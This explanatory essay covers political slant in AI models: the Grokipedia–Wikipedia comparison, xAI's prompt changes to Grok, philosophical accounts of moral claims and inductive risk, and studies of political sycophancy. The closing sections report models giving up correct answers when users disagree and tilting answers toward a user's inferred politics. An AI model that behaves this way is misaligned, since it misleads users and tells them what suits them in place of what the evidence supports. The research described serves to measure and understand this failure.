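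In February 2026, 89% of Republican politicians' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democrats'. The average Democrat's biography had almost the same slant on both sites. Researchers found that politicians' ideology explained this pattern better than favouritism towards Republicans did.

For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, they compared lean with DW-NOMINATE, the score based on voting records, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. In November, each one-point increase in that score raised a biography's lean by 0.210 on Wikipedia and 0.437 on Grokipedia, about twice as much. The difference between the two sites fits this formula:

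shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

A positive shift means that Grokipedia leans further right than Wikipedia. The formula gives these results for four imaginary politicians:

- **Very liberal (−0.6):** −0.07, so the biography moves left.
- **Fairly liberal (−0.3):** almost exactly 0.
- **Centrist (0):** 0.07 to the right.
- **Fairly conservative (0.5):** 0.18 to the right.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party. That is mostly right, but the stretching is centred at about −0.3, among the Democrats, rather than in the middle. Roughly half of the Democrats' biographies therefore move left and half move right, while nearly all Republican ones move right. The 0.067 is a rightward shift on top of the stretching. Whether it adds a bias or corrects one depends on how neutral Wikipedia is, which this comparison doesn't measure.

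The researchers also tested whether Grokipedia favoured politicians whom Musk supported. They compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political organisation, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races where it had spent nothing. The average shift was 0.172 for the first group and 0.156 for the second, a difference well within the margin of error. With so few politicians, the test could only rule out a large effect in their favour.

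Their main caveat is that the classifier can't separate describing a politician's views from siding with them. For example, Ohio governor Mike DeWine signed a law banning most abortions after a heartbeat is detectable. Wikipedia reports the signing, while Grokipedia adds that DeWine is "a longstanding pro-life advocate". With that addition, the classifier's probability that the author supports conservatives rises from almost 0 to almost 1. But the phrase may well be a fair description, and opponents of the law could use it too.

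Grokipedia's articles are also much longer, which leaves more room to describe politicians' positions. Length alone doesn't explain the result, since the ratio stayed close to two among the articles nearest in length to Wikipedia's. But people would need to label a sample of sentences as description or support to tell how much of the result is bias.

Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. Some evidence from another task indicates that it may exaggerate differences more generally. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) had several models rate the partisanship of 10,000 episodes, and Grok 4.1 Fast gave more extreme scores than GPT-4o at both ends of the scale. If Grok does tend to exaggerate differences, it could have done so here without Musk asking for it.

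### Why did it only partly work?

One explanation is that it is hard to make facts fit an ideology. The philosopher Dan Williams makes a related argument in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", published on the site Conspicuous Cognition in March 2026. As the Ukrainian news site Hvylya summarises it, social media helped populists by exposing voters to views that elites had kept out of public debate, including conspiracy theories and quack science. In this account, language models instead pull people back towards expert consensus, which makes them "a kind of anti-social" media. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* describes survey data that an article used to support a similar contrast.

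If this argument is right, xAI should find it easy to change Grok's value judgements and hard to change its answers about facts. The fact-checking results fit this fairly well, since Grok's verdicts stayed close to those of professional fact-checkers and a rival model, despite Musk's complaints about the media that such checkers rely on.

The Times test fits much worse. Abortion and discrimination are largely disputes about values, yet Grok's answers on them stayed left. A new prompt was enough to change its answer to the factual question of which side had been more violent. Bianchi and colleagues also found that partisan examples moved models mostly on economic questions, so social topics may be harder to shift in many models. The balance of views in training text, or safety training against offensive answers, could cause this even if the left-leaning answers are no truer.

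A second explanation is that xAI used crude tools. Adding a few sentences to a system prompt is easy, but it leaves the model's defaults mostly intact, as the business version of Grok showed. Chen and colleagues shifted GPT-3.5's political views a long way by training it on about a thousand partisan answers, far fewer than xAI could have produced. If this explanation is right, the limited shift in July 2025 is weak evidence of what a determined developer could do.

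This explanation accounts for more of the evidence from 2025, though it assumes that xAI could have fine-tuned Grok without making it worse at other things. In the election test from October 2026, Grok picked Republicans when it could search and mostly refused when it couldn't. It may have the same moderate defaults as before and be finding different websites, so the test doesn't prove that xAI has since found better ways to change Grok's politics.

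The third reading concerns the risk that a political shift will go unnoticed, and it doesn't depend on why the attempt fell short. When Grok praised Hitler, there was an outcry, and xAI withdrew the prompt within days. A small move to the right on half of all political questions is much harder to notice. Reporters could measure that change only because xAI had published its old prompts. A company that kept its prompts secret and moved its model to the left could be harder still to catch.

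Grokipedia also reaches people through other AI systems, which had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to figures that Koch and Posztos quote. On X, Grok may be displacing Community Notes, a check on its mistakes. Volunteers write these notes to correct posts, and a note appears only if enough other volunteers rate it helpful. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou which found that people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's arrival than earlier trends predicted. In the sample that Wack and Warren studied, Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a visible note.

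An essay from the Prindle Institute adds a philosophical objection that would apply even if Grok were accurate today. In the republican tradition of political thought (unrelated to the US party), people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere with their lives at will, even if that person never uses it. Users who rely on Grok to learn what is true depend in this way on whoever controls its instructions. Publishing the prompts lets people see some of the changes xAI makes but gives them no power to prevent further changes.

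## Can a value judgement be correct?

The New York Times could show that Grok's answers had moved right, but not whether its answers about abortion or discrimination had become worse. Evidence can settle which of two factual answers is better, but philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. The main positions are moral realism, error theory and expressivism. People can hold any of the three whether they support or oppose the death penalty.

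### Moral realism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), realists believe that moral claims are meant to report facts and that some of them are true. For a realist, "The death penalty is wrong" is true or false in the same way as "Nyx is a black cat". If it is true, people who support executions are mistaken, however sincere they are.

The best argument for realism is that it fits how people treat their own moral opinions. Someone who used to defend slavery and now condemns it will usually say they were wrong before, not that their tastes have changed. Agreement also doesn't seem to settle moral questions. Dancy (2011) points out in *Moral realism* that people can't make an action right by agreeing that it is, just as they can't make a bomb safe by agreeing that it is. If so, a poll in which most people support executions can't show that executions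 are right.

The main objection to realism is that moral disagreement lasts so long. Realists reply that many moral disputes are really about facts. For example, a person might support the death penalty because they think it deters murder, and change their mind if they stop believing that. Emotion and self-interest explain some of the other disputes. But people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether murderers deserve to die. A realist has to say that one side is missing something, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out which side it is.

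More facts about executions wouldn't be enough to settle whether the death penalty is wrong. David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from premises that only describe the world. "Courts have condemned innocent people" supports "The death penalty is wrong" only if we add a moral premise, such as that a state must never risk killing the innocent. Realists answer that other subjects have similar gaps. Biological conclusions don't follow from premises that leave out biology, for example, and nobody gives up on biology for that reason. Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument, because it defends morality by pointing out that a respectable subject has the same supposed fault.

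Another objection is that moral feelings probably spread through evolution because they helped people cooperate and survive, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they also matched independent moral facts. Some realists reply that evolution didn't shape human brains for abstract physics either, yet people are good at it. This shows that an evolved mind can learn things that were no use to its ancestors. But physicists can test their theories by experiment, and it is much less clear how anyone could test a moral theory.

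### Error theory

J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), agreed with realists that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts, but denied that the world contains any facts that would make those claims true. On his view, someone who makes a moral claim is like an astrologer who says that Mercury caused a person to miss a train, because both are trying to report a fact and failing.

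Mackie gave two main arguments. Pomona College's notes for *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) summarise the argument from relativity, a little crudely, as the observation that all cultures agree on physics and maths but disagree about ethics. The other is the argument from queerness, meaning strangeness. In a passage quoted in Harvard University lecture notes (2018), Mackie wrote that objectively wrong actions would have "not-to-be-doneness somehow built into" them. Ordinary properties such as mass or temperature don't by themselves require anyone to do or avoid anything. People would also need a special faculty to detect such requirements, unlike sight or any other way they learn about the world.

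If Mackie was right, "The death penalty is wrong" is false, but so is "Murderers deserve to die".

The simple version of error theory, that all moral claims are false, raises a puzzle. If it is false that the death penalty is wrong, it seems to follow that the death penalty is permissible, which sounds like another moral claim. Some philosophers therefore limit the theory to claims that something is good, bad, right or wrong, or say that such claims are neither true nor false. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* discusses these versions and argues that, contrary to the usual reading, Mackie wasn't a moral nihilist of any kind.

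The main objection to the argument from queerness is that it would also rule out facts about what people ought to believe. Suppose a DNA test clears a prisoner. People who know about the test ought to stop believing that the prisoner is guilty, and this "ought" seems as strange as a moral one. If facts can't require anything of us, then it isn't true that we ought to believe what the evidence supports, or that we ought to accept Mackie's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even calling evidence good or bad is an evaluation.

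An error theorist can reply that people ought to follow the evidence only if they want true beliefs. That avoids the strangeness, but the demand then doesn't apply to someone who would rather be comfortable than right. The objection matters for accuracy as well as morality, because the usual standard for an accurate answer is agreement with the *best* available evidence, and someone who dismisses every evaluation as false can't consistently keep that standard.

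### Expressivism

Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes, and that realists and error theorists both mistake them for statements of fact. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), an early version of this view, argues that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money. The word "wrongly" adds no further fact and works like a tone of horror. On this view, "The death penalty is wrong" expresses disapproval of executions, and disapproval is neither true nor false.

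The best argument for expressivism starts from the link between moral claims and motivation. Suppose someone says that executions are wrong but doesn't care whether the state carries them out. Most listeners would doubt that they meant it. Nobody would have the same doubt about a person who says that Nyx is a black cat but doesn't care about cats. Expressivists explain the difference by saying that a moral judgement is itself an attitude for or against something. Realists answer that a severely depressed person might sincerely believe that executions are wrong and feel nothing. They also point out that plainly factual claims, such as "this will hurt", can motivate people too.

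The hardest problem for expressivists is one that Peter Geach raised in the 1960s, drawing on the logician Gottlob Frege. Consider this argument:

1. If the death penalty is wrong, then paying an executioner is wrong.
2. The death penalty is wrong.
3. So paying an executioner is wrong.

The argument is clearly valid. But someone who approves of the death penalty can accept the first premise, so "wrong" doesn't express disapproval there. If it does express disapproval in the second premise, the word changes meaning between the premises, and the argument should be invalid.

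In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Allan Gibbard treated moral judgements as something like plans, and asked which combinations of plans each judgement rules out. The premise "If the death penalty is wrong, paying executioners is wrong" rules out opposing the death penalty while accepting the payments. The premise "The death penalty is wrong" rules out accepting the death penalty. Anyone who accepts both premises must therefore oppose the payments. This let Gibbard explain why the argument is valid without appealing to moral facts. Critics object that he assumed what he needed to explain, which is why rejecting a plan conflicts with holding it in the same way that denying a claim conflicts with believing it.

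The idea that moral claims express plans also helps explain moral disagreement. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty are in conflict because a country can't follow both a plan to keep it and a plan to abolish it. If their claims only expressed feelings, they would be no more in conflict than someone who likes coffee and someone who likes tea.

### When is the other side's answer an error?

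Suppose a model answers that the death penalty is wrong. Whether a user who supports executions can correctly call this an error depends on which theory of value judgements is right.

| View | What "The death penalty is wrong" is | What the user can say |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | A claim that is true or false | The answer is false, and the user's own view may be true |
| Error theory | A false claim | The answer is false, but so is "Murderers deserve to die" |
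| Expressivism | An expression of disapproval | The user disagrees, or the disapproval rests on a factual mistake |

Only realism allows the user to say that their own answer is right and the model's is wrong as a matter of fact. Some philosophers hold that a moral claim can be true relative to one speaker's standards and false relative to another's.

The last row needs a qualification, because many expressivists now use the word "true" for moral claims. They accept minimalism, the view that saying "It is true that executions are wrong" adds nothing to saying "Executions are wrong". An expressivist who supports executions can then call the model's answer false, but this only expresses their support again. It doesn't point to anything the other side could discover by investigating further.

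On all three theories, a developer can still, as argued earlier, teach a model one side's values without teaching it any false factual claims. A moral mistake, if there is such a thing, isn't a mistake about deterrence or wrongful convictions. But an error theorist would say that training a model to affirm any moral claim, left or right, trains it to say something false. A realist would say that this depends on the claim, and an expressivist would say that it never happens.

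A developer can't use any of these theories to grade answers. Even if realism is true, realists disagree about which moral claims are true, and no dataset lists the true ones. A grader who marks "The death penalty is wrong" as accurate or inaccurate is relying on their own moral view.

### Words that carry a judgement

Values are hard to keep out of a model's answers because many answers that look like plain descriptions contain them, even without words like "wrong" and "good". The philosopher Bernard Williams drew attention to "thick" terms, such as "cruel", "brave" and "treacherous", which describe and evaluate at the same time. Facts limit how people can use these terms, so nobody could call a painless haircut cruel. But calling an execution cruel also condemns it.

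Philosophers disagree about how the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick term fit together. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, describe a thick term roughly as one whose meaning includes both descriptive and evaluative criteria. They note that Pekka Väyrynen thinks only the descriptive criteria belong to the meaning. If Väyrynen is right, "Lethal injection is cruel" could be literally true even for someone who doesn't condemn it, though most listeners would still hear a condemnation. An accuracy test that includes a sentence like this therefore also tests values, unless all its graders agree on which criteria belong to the meaning.

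In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) tried to explain why people argue endlessly about some words. People who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils normally agree about what "painted in oils" means, but people who disagree about whether it is a work of art may not agree about what counts as one.

Gallie's main example is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. It has no points, judges or final, and the champions are whichever team plays best. Each team has its own style. One relies on speed, and others care more about direction, height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their team the true champions and try to win over everyone else.

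For Gallie, a concept is essentially contested if it meets five conditions:

- It credits something with a valued achievement.
- The achievement has several parts.
- People can reasonably rank those parts differently.
- What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways that nobody can predict.
- Each side knows that others use the word differently, and uses it against them.

Democracy is one of Gallie's examples. Suppose an unelected court strikes down a popular law to protect a minority. Someone who thinks democracy is mainly about majority rule may call the decision undemocratic, while someone who puts more weight on equal rights may say it protects democracy. They can disagree even if both know everything about the court and the law.

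One team may want to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, but Gallie argues that they are playing the same game if they both learned it from the same exemplar, a team or tradition that everyone accepts as showing how to play. They rank its qualities differently, but they are still trying to live up to it. This is his reply to the objection that people in such disputes are using one word for two concepts, and so only imagine that they are competing.

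Gallie's theory works better for democracy, which has a long shared history, than for cruelty. Cruelty isn't an achievement, so it fails his first condition, and there is no admired example of it that both sides are trying to follow. The theory therefore can't explain every political argument about words.

Plunkett and Sundell give an explanation that doesn't require an exemplar, using a sports radio debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Everyone knew how fast Secretariat was and which races he had won. One side used "athlete" for animals as well as people and the other didn't, so each may have said something true in its own sense of the word. They still disagreed, because each was pushing for its own way of using the word. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation.

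One political example is whether waterboarding is torture. Someone who says it is may be following the United Nations, which defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. Someone who says it isn't may be using the definition from a 2002 US Justice Department document, which required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant bodily function. The choice of definition has serious consequences because laws and moral rules forbid torture.

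In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques objects that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Simple cases support this. Two officials could agree that waterboarding is torture and still disagree about whether to allow it, and two geographers could argue about whether Missouri is in the Midwest with no moral question at stake. Plunkett and Sundell can accept these cases, since they claim only that many disputes about values involve negotiating over a word. But the cases show that agreeing on a word's meaning may not resolve a dispute about values.

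### Can a model just define its terms?

One practical reply is that a model should give the definition it is using and then report the facts. Asked whether waterboarding is torture, it could explain, without answering yes or no, that the practice fits the United Nations definition if it causes severe suffering, and that the 2002 definition was much harder to meet. Supporters and opponents could both check that answer, and readers who reject a definition could see where it was used.

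This works well for many questions, but some judgement remains. The United Nations definition includes the word "severe", and people can disagree about how much suffering is severe. The model could define that too, perhaps with a pain scale, but someone would still have to choose the cut-off. Choosing which definitions to mention also takes judgement. A model that gives only the 2002 definition may describe it accurately but leave most readers with a very unusual idea of torture.

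In some cases, choosing a definition avoids the question. American judges applying the ban on "cruel and unusual" punishments had to decide which punishments the law should rule out, and they couldn't do that by picking a convenient meaning for "cruel". Someone who asks a chatbot whether the death penalty is cruel may want to know something similar. The chatbot can give the relevant facts and explain what people count as cruel, but it can't answer the question just by choosing a definition.

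### How sure is sure enough?

Values can also affect an answer that contains no moral words. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it. That decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, a factory should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

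Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk. A simple formula shows how it could affect what someone asserts. Suppose a person must either assert a claim or deny it, and that correct answers cost nothing. Let:

- **p** be the probability that the claim is true
- **A** be the cost of wrongly asserting it
- **D** be the cost of wrongly denying it

Asserting the claim is a mistake only if the claim is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. Denying it is a mistake only if it is true, so its expected cost is p × D. Asserting is better when:

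(1 − p) × A < p × D

Adding p × A to both sides gives A < p × (A + D), and dividing by A + D gives the rule:

**assert the claim if p > A / (A + D)**

Suppose the evidence gives a probability of 0.8 that a factory's waste causes cancer, and a health campaigner and a factory owner both accept this figure.

- **The campaigner** thinks a false alarm would be a small problem and a missed danger a disaster, so A is 1 and D is 9. The threshold is 1/10, or 0.1. Asserting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and denying has one of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. The campaigner asserts the claim.
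- **The owner** thinks a false alarm would needlessly destroy hundreds of jobs, so A is 9 and D is 1. The threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. Asserting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and denying has one of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The owner denies the claim.

Both are reasoning consistently from the same evidence, and they give opposite answers to a factual question.

Letting people stay silent doesn't remove the effect of values. If silence carries a penalty of 0.5 whether or not the claim is true, the owner will stay silent, because 0.5 is less than both 0.8 and 1.8. The campaigner will still assert the claim.

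The owner's denial in the original example should look suspicious, though, because they think the waste probably does cause cancer. The campaigner's threshold of 0.1 has the same problem, because they would say the waste causes cancer even if they thought it probably didn't. The formula works well for deciding what to do under uncertainty, such as whether to install a filter, but it is a bad guide to what to tell others unless it counts being misled as one of the harms.

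### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, made a related objection to Rudner. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The batch may be safe enough to give to pet monkeys but not to children. If the laboratory simply accepts that the vaccine is safe, a doctor may give children a vaccine that isn't safe enough for them, and if it uses the strictest standard, a vet may reject a batch that is safe enough for monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let each person judge how bad each kind of error would be for their own decision.

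The threshold rule is a special case of a more general rule in Jeffrey's paper. For each possibility, you subtract the value of the second action from the value of the first and multiply the result by the probability of that possibility. You then add up these products and choose the first action if the total is positive. In the factory waste example, asserting is better than denying by D if the claim is true and worse by A if it is false. The total is p × D − (1 − p) × A, which is positive exactly when p is above the threshold. Jeffrey and Rudner could therefore agree on the mathematics, but they disagreed about whether the scientist should supply the values of D and A.

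Jeffrey's advice suits a chatbot even better than a laboratory, because a chatbot may give the same answer to a doctor, a vet and millions of other people. In the example, the chatbot could give a probability of about 80% that the waste causes cancer, and both the campaigner and the owner could accept that answer.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his proposal. I think Rudner's point is correct but often unimportant. If a scientist reports 0.8 when the evidence really supports 0.78, few decisions will change. His point matters more when reasonable methods give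 very different probabilities.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes how pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. The slides came from a study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978, in which rats received dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined them for that study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. The seven pathologists who did the last review couldn't agree on some slides and settled them by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that review.

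A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as cancer will protect the public but may impose needless costs on industry, while one who counts none will do the reverse. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally reduce bias, but at the higher doses the pathologists could tell from other liver damage. Any probability later calculated from their counts would also depend on how they classified the borderline slides.

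Douglas finds similar choices at other stages. Researchers have to choose a level of statistical significance, which is how unlikely a result must be to arise by chance before they count it as real. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. Testing more animals would reduce both, but a two-year study with 200 rats cost about $3 million. With only 50 rats at each dose, researchers can't reliably detect a dose that gives cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, because they would expect an average of only half an extra case. When a low dose shows no effect, they have to decide whether it is safe or whether the study was too small to tell.

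Douglas also argues that Jeffrey's division of labour ignores the authority of scientists. People act on what scientists say, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of a mistake. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of Steele's argument concerns how advisers have to report their results. Choosing between "likely" and "very likely", for instance, means applying a threshold, so the adviser has to decide whether it would be worse to overstate the probability or understate it. The same choice arises when a chatbot answers in words rather than numbers.

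Jeffrey's approach can accommodate some of these points. The pathologists could have reported how many slides were borderline, and given one tumour count that included them and another that left them out. A model could describe a disputed study in the same way. But scientists make too many small choices to report them all, so someone has to decide which ones matter enough to mention.

Douglas distinguishes between two roles for values. They can help decide how much evidence is enough, but they can't count as evidence, so people still can't believe whatever suits their politics. A pathologist may treat a doubtful slide as cancer because missing a cancer would be worse than a false alarm, but may not diagnose cancer from a clear slide out of dislike for the chemical industry. Similarly, the campaigner and the owner can disagree about whether 0.8 is high enough to close the factory, but neither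 can change the 0.8 to suit the outcome they want.

A tester could therefore check a model that seems to lean to one side on factual questions by asking it for probabilities as well as verdicts. If two versions of a model give the same probabilities but different verdicts, they may differ only in which mistakes they treat as worse. If their probabilities differ on the same evidence, either at least one is misjudging the evidence or they have made different choices about how to read it. A tester should also compare claims with similar stakes on opposite sides. A model that asserts left-leaning claims at a probability of 0.6 but right-leaning ones only at 0.9, or the reverse, is slanted even if all its probabilities are accurate.

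## Does the correct answer depend on who is asking?

A model can treat people unevenly by answering the same question differently for two askers, but sometimes the answers should differ. For example, someone in Texas and someone in Michigan need different answers about whether a local court can sentence a murderer to death. One way to tell whether a difference is harmless is to write both answers out in full, without words like "here" or "I", and check whether one person could accept both.

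| What the answer depends on | Question | Answer to one asker | Answer to another | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The asker's circumstances | Can a state court here pass a death sentence? | In Texas, yes | In Michigan, no | No |
| Values the asker has stated | Should I support the death penalty? | If the state must never risk killing an innocent person, no | If murderers deserve death even at that risk, yes | No |
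| An identity the model infers | Does the death penalty deter murder? | Yes, research shows that it does (to a presumed conservative) | No, research shows that it doesn't (to a presumed liberal) | Yes |

The answers about state courts are compatible because they are about different places, but the model may infer the wrong place. A user who writes "colour" may live in Britain, Canada or India, so a model that infers a country should name it in the answer.

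The answers about supporting the death penalty are conditional statements, and people of any political view could accept both. They are harmless only as long as the model keeps the "if" and gives everyone the same facts. A model that told the supporter that research has proved the death penalty deters crime would be changing the evidence to suit the user's values.

The answers about deterrence can't both be true, and neither is accurate given what the National Research Council concluded. The guess about the user may also be wrong, since some conservatives oppose the death penalty. Users are unlikely to notice, because each sees only one answer.

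This check misses selective emphasis. In the earlier example of ten studies, a model could describe the three supporting studies to one user and the seven contrary ones to another. One person could accept every sentence in both answers, yet the two users would form opposite beliefs. A tester should also compare how likely each answer makes the claim seem.

### Can two people disagree and both be right?

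Suppose Maya says the death penalty is wrong and Tom says it isn't, though they agree on all the facts about executions. If moral truth varied from person to person, a model might be able to give them opposite answers and be right both times.

Invariantists hold that a moral claim has the same truth value for everyone, so either Maya or Tom is mistaken. Most moral realists agree. Invariantism seems odd for taste, however. MacFarlane (2014), in *Assessment Sensitivity*, gives the example of someone who bites into a tart apple and calls it tasty. If tastiness were an objective property like redness, people would have a very poor way of detecting it, because they call food tasty when they like its flavour. Invariantism is more plausible for morality, where people usually give reasons as well as reactions.

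Contextualists hold that a sentence's meaning can depend on who says it. Weatherson and Shirreff (2017), in *Relativism*, give an uncontroversial example: if they both said "I'm Canadian", one would be right and the other wrong. In the simplest contextualist theory of morality, Maya's sentence means that the death penalty violates Maya's standards, and Tom's means that it doesn't violate Tom's. Both sentences are true, but Maya and Tom no longer disagree, because Tom can accept that executions violate Maya's standards.

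Contextualists also struggle to explain why people take back what they said. In another example from Weatherson and Shirreff, Kim says at eight that Lunchables, a packaged lunch for children, are delicious. At 26, she says that this was wrong. But if she only meant at eight that she liked Lunchables, what she said was true, and she has nothing to take back.

A contextualist can reply that moral words refer to the standards of a group. But if Maya and Tom belong to different groups, they still aren't disagreeing on this view. If they belong to the same group, one of them is mistaken about its standards, which is close to what invariantists think. A better reply may be that they are arguing over which standards to use, as Plunkett and Sundell suggest for many disputes about words.

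The philosopher Max Kölbel tried to make room for faultless disagreement, in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. On his view, Tom denies exactly what Maya asserts, but the claim is true or false only relative to a set of standards, and each speaker is right or wrong by their own standards. Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, points out that an onlooker can then say both speak truly, much as people talk about "your truth" and "my truth".

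MacFarlane doesn't count this as real relativism, because the truth of each person's statement is still the same for every judge. In assessment relativism, his own theory, it depends on the standards of whoever is judging the statement. Weatherson and Shirreff show the difference with a formula. Let f be the rule that gives a sentence its truth value, u the situation in which someone says it, and a the situation in which someone judges it. Let w be the state of the world and p the relevant standards:

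- **Speaker's standards (Kölbel):** the statement is true if f(u, w(u), p(u)) = true.
- **Judge's standards (MacFarlane):** the statement is true, as judged from a, if f(u, w(u), p(a)) = true.

Only the last letter changes, but it changes who can call whom mistaken.

| View | Is Maya's statement true? | Is Tom's statement true? |
|---|---|---|
| Invariantism | The same answer for every judge | The opposite answer, for every judge |
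| Contextualism | Yes, as a claim about Maya's standards | Yes, as a claim about Tom's standards |
| Speaker's standards | Yes, for every judge | Yes, for every judge |
| Judge's standards | Yes for Maya, no for Tom | No for Maya, yes for Tom |

MacFarlane's theory explains why Maya and Tom disagree, since no single judge can call both statements true. It also explains Kim's case, since the childhood claim is false by Kim's adult tastes. It can explain the realists' example of the former defender of slavery in the same way, without assuming any moral facts.

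Critics of faultless disagreement have a short argument that it is impossible:

1. Either the death penalty is wrong or it isn't.
2. If it is wrong, Tom believes something false.
3. If it isn't wrong, Maya believes something false.
4. Believing something false is a mistake.
5. So Maya or Tom has made a mistake.

An assessment relativist can accept every step. Maya and Tom will each conclude that the other is mistaken, and no neutral standards exist to settle which of them is. But then their disagreement is faultless only in the weak sense that each has applied their own standards properly. Such a disagreement is hard to tell apart from an ordinary one, in which each side thinks the other is wrong.

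Another objection, which goes back to Gareth Evans, is that people can't aim to say true things if the truth of what they say depends on who judges it later. MacFarlane answers with two rules. Speakers should assert only what is true by their own current standards, and they should take it back if it turns out false by standards they hold later. The first rule gives speakers a definite target because, as *Can we make sense of MacFarlane's relative truth?* (2017) explains, they are the judges of their own assertions when they make them. The second is harder to defend, because it isn't obvious why anyone should take back a statement that broke no rule when they made it.

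Many people who condemn executions think executions would be wrong whatever anyone's standards were, and a relativist has to tell them that they misunderstand their own claim. MacFarlane doesn't extend relativism to everything, and still thinks science can discover facts about an objective world. Whether executions reduce murders doesn't depend on anyone's values, so relativism about morality can't make opposite answers about deterrence both true.

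### Whose standards count when a model answers?

Suppose a chatbot tells Maya that the death penalty is wrong and tells Tom that it isn't. We could judge both answers by the developer's standards, since the developer wrote the rules that shaped the chatbot. By any one consistent set of standards, at least one of the answers is false.

Another option is to use each user's standards. Both answers are then true, but only because they mean "by your standards, it is wrong" and "by your standards, it isn't". These are the harmless conditional answers from the first table with the condition left out. The omission matters because Maya may think the chatbot reached her view independently, when it only repeated her values back to her.

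A later reader may have different standards from both Maya and Tom. On MacFarlane's theory, a reader who finds both conversations will judge at least one of the answers false. A reader who finds only Maya's answer, quoted on a website, won't know which values she had stated. Including the standard in the answer solves the problem for all of these readers, because "If the state must never risk killing an innocent person, the death penalty is wrong" means the same thing to Maya, Tom and a stranger.

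### What happens when users reveal their politics?

Early research on sycophancy mostly used opinion questions. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) still uses a test released by Perez and colleagues, in which a model reads a profile of a user with a stated opinion and then answers a multiple-choice question. The model counts as sycophantic if its answer matches the user's opinion. The test can't show whether sycophancy makes a model less accurate, because its political questions ask for opinions.

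Later experiments used questions with correct answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study by Fanous and colleagues in which models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of medical and mathematical cases after a user disagreed. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average.

A model can have good reason to consider a user's opinion, since users often know things. If it defers for that reason, it should defer more to experts than to beginners. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, users' claimed level of expertise changed each model's rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 percentage points.

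*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) varied the user's politics while keeping the questions the same. It asked six models questions from Pew surveys and compared their answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' 70–77% of the time when they had no information about the user. This fell to 14–43% when the user asked "as a conservative Republican" and rose to 85–93% for a progressive Democrat.

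The imbalance arises partly because the models already match Democrats on three quarters of the questions, which leaves little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models may also treat an unidentified user as left-leaning. When they asked the models which answer such a user wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. This is limited evidence for their suggestion, because a model's account of what a user wants may not describe what drives its answers. Either way, a left-leaning score from a test with no information about the user doesn't reliably predict the answers a conservative will get.

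A user's stated opinion can affect a model's answers very differently from their stated identity. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately on 13 models, scoring answers from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Models that shifted a lot in response to one tended to shift less in response to the other. With Llama 3.3 70B, the gap between answers to right-leaning and left-leaning users was 4.6 points when users gave only an identity and 10.3 points when they gave only an opinion. With Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15.8 points for identities and 5.2 points in the opposite direction for opinions, as its answers moved away from the opinions users stated.

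Some users in the experiment had a profile from Pew's "Committed Conservatives" group but expressed a left-leaning opinion. Kimi K2.5's answers to them still moved 6.9 points to the right, as if the group mattered more than the stated opinion. The prompts may have encouraged this by telling the model that it was writing for a user with that background and forbidding it to mention this.
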